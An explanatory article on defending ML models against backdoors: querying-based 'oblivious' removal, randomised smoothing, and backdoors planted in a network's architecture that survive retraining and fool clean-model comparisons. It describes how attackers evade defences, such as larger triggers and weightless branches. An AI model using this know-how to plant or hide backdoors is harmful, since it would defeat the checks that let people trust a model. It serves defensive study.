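A defender may be able to remove a backdoor she can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Its methods use the suspect model only by querying it, and their guarantees depend on the true task having a simple structure.

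The idea comes from work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To calculate 37 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 68. She asks the program for 37 + 68, which is 5, then 25 − 68, which is 57, and then 5 + 57, which is 62. She never asks for 37 + 25 directly, so an error there can't affect her. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

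For a task that is close to linear, the defender chooses two random points on a line through the input she wants to classify, so that each point, taken separately, looks like an ordinary input. The model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs, so its answers at these points are probably good. She then extends the straight line through the two answers to her input. If the true rule is 3x + 1 and her input is 10, she might ask about 2 and 4, get 7 and 13, and calculate 31. A backdoor that makes the model answer 1,000 at 10 has no effect. She repeats the procedure several times and takes the median result.

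Small errors grow when she extends the line. If the two answers were 7.1 and 12.9, she would calculate 30.3 instead of 31. In the basic method, errors can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. But she needs no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A similar method works for polynomials.

Another method produces a whole clean model. It assumes that inputs are random strings of +1s and −1s and that the true labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function. Such a function is a sum of products of inputs, such as 0.6x₁x₄ + 0.4x₂, in which every coefficient is fairly large. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender uses the suspect model to find which products matter, then estimates their coefficients from her own clean data. The attacker has almost no influence on the final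 model.

The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a small labelled sample, but she generally has to assume that the true task has the required structure. The correct label of a photograph, for example, is very unlikely to be close to a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on practical models.

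A more familiar technique, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers on several noisy copies of an input. It can remove the effect of small triggers, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this under certain conditions. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger trigger, or make the model wrong on every input near the target input. The linear method avoids this problem because it queries the model on ordinary inputs that are usually far from the suspicious one.

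### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker who supplies the architecture can put a backdoor in the network's fixed operations instead of its weights. For example, the code might include a branch that responds to a certain pattern in the image and changes the final scores. If this branch has no trainable weights, the backdoor survives even when the defender retrains the network from scratch. Clean images barely activate the branch, so training on them does little to counteract it.

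Comparing models with the same architecture can't reveal this backdoor, because the supposedly clean reference models have it too. If the defender subtracts a base model's weights, the branch doesn't appear in the difference. If she trains shadow models, the ones she labels clean also contain the branch. Trigger inversion might still find the pattern, but if she sets her threshold using supposedly clean models with the same architecture, she will conclude that such a small trigger is normal.

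The defender can find the backdoor by inspecting the computation graph, which lists the network's operations and how they connect. If the architecture has a published design, she can check the graph for operations or connections that the design doesn't include. She can also copy the weights into her own trusted implementation of the design, which won't contain the backdoor's extra branch.

A new architecture has no published design to compare with, so the defender has to account for every path from the input to the output, starting with those that bypass the trained layers or use unexplained constants. This would reveal the simplest form of the signature backdoor, which runs a signature check alongside the original classifier. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep. An attacker could therefore build such a check from ordinary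 layers without making a deep network any deeper, and the defender would have to examine the layers' sizes and weights as well as the graph.
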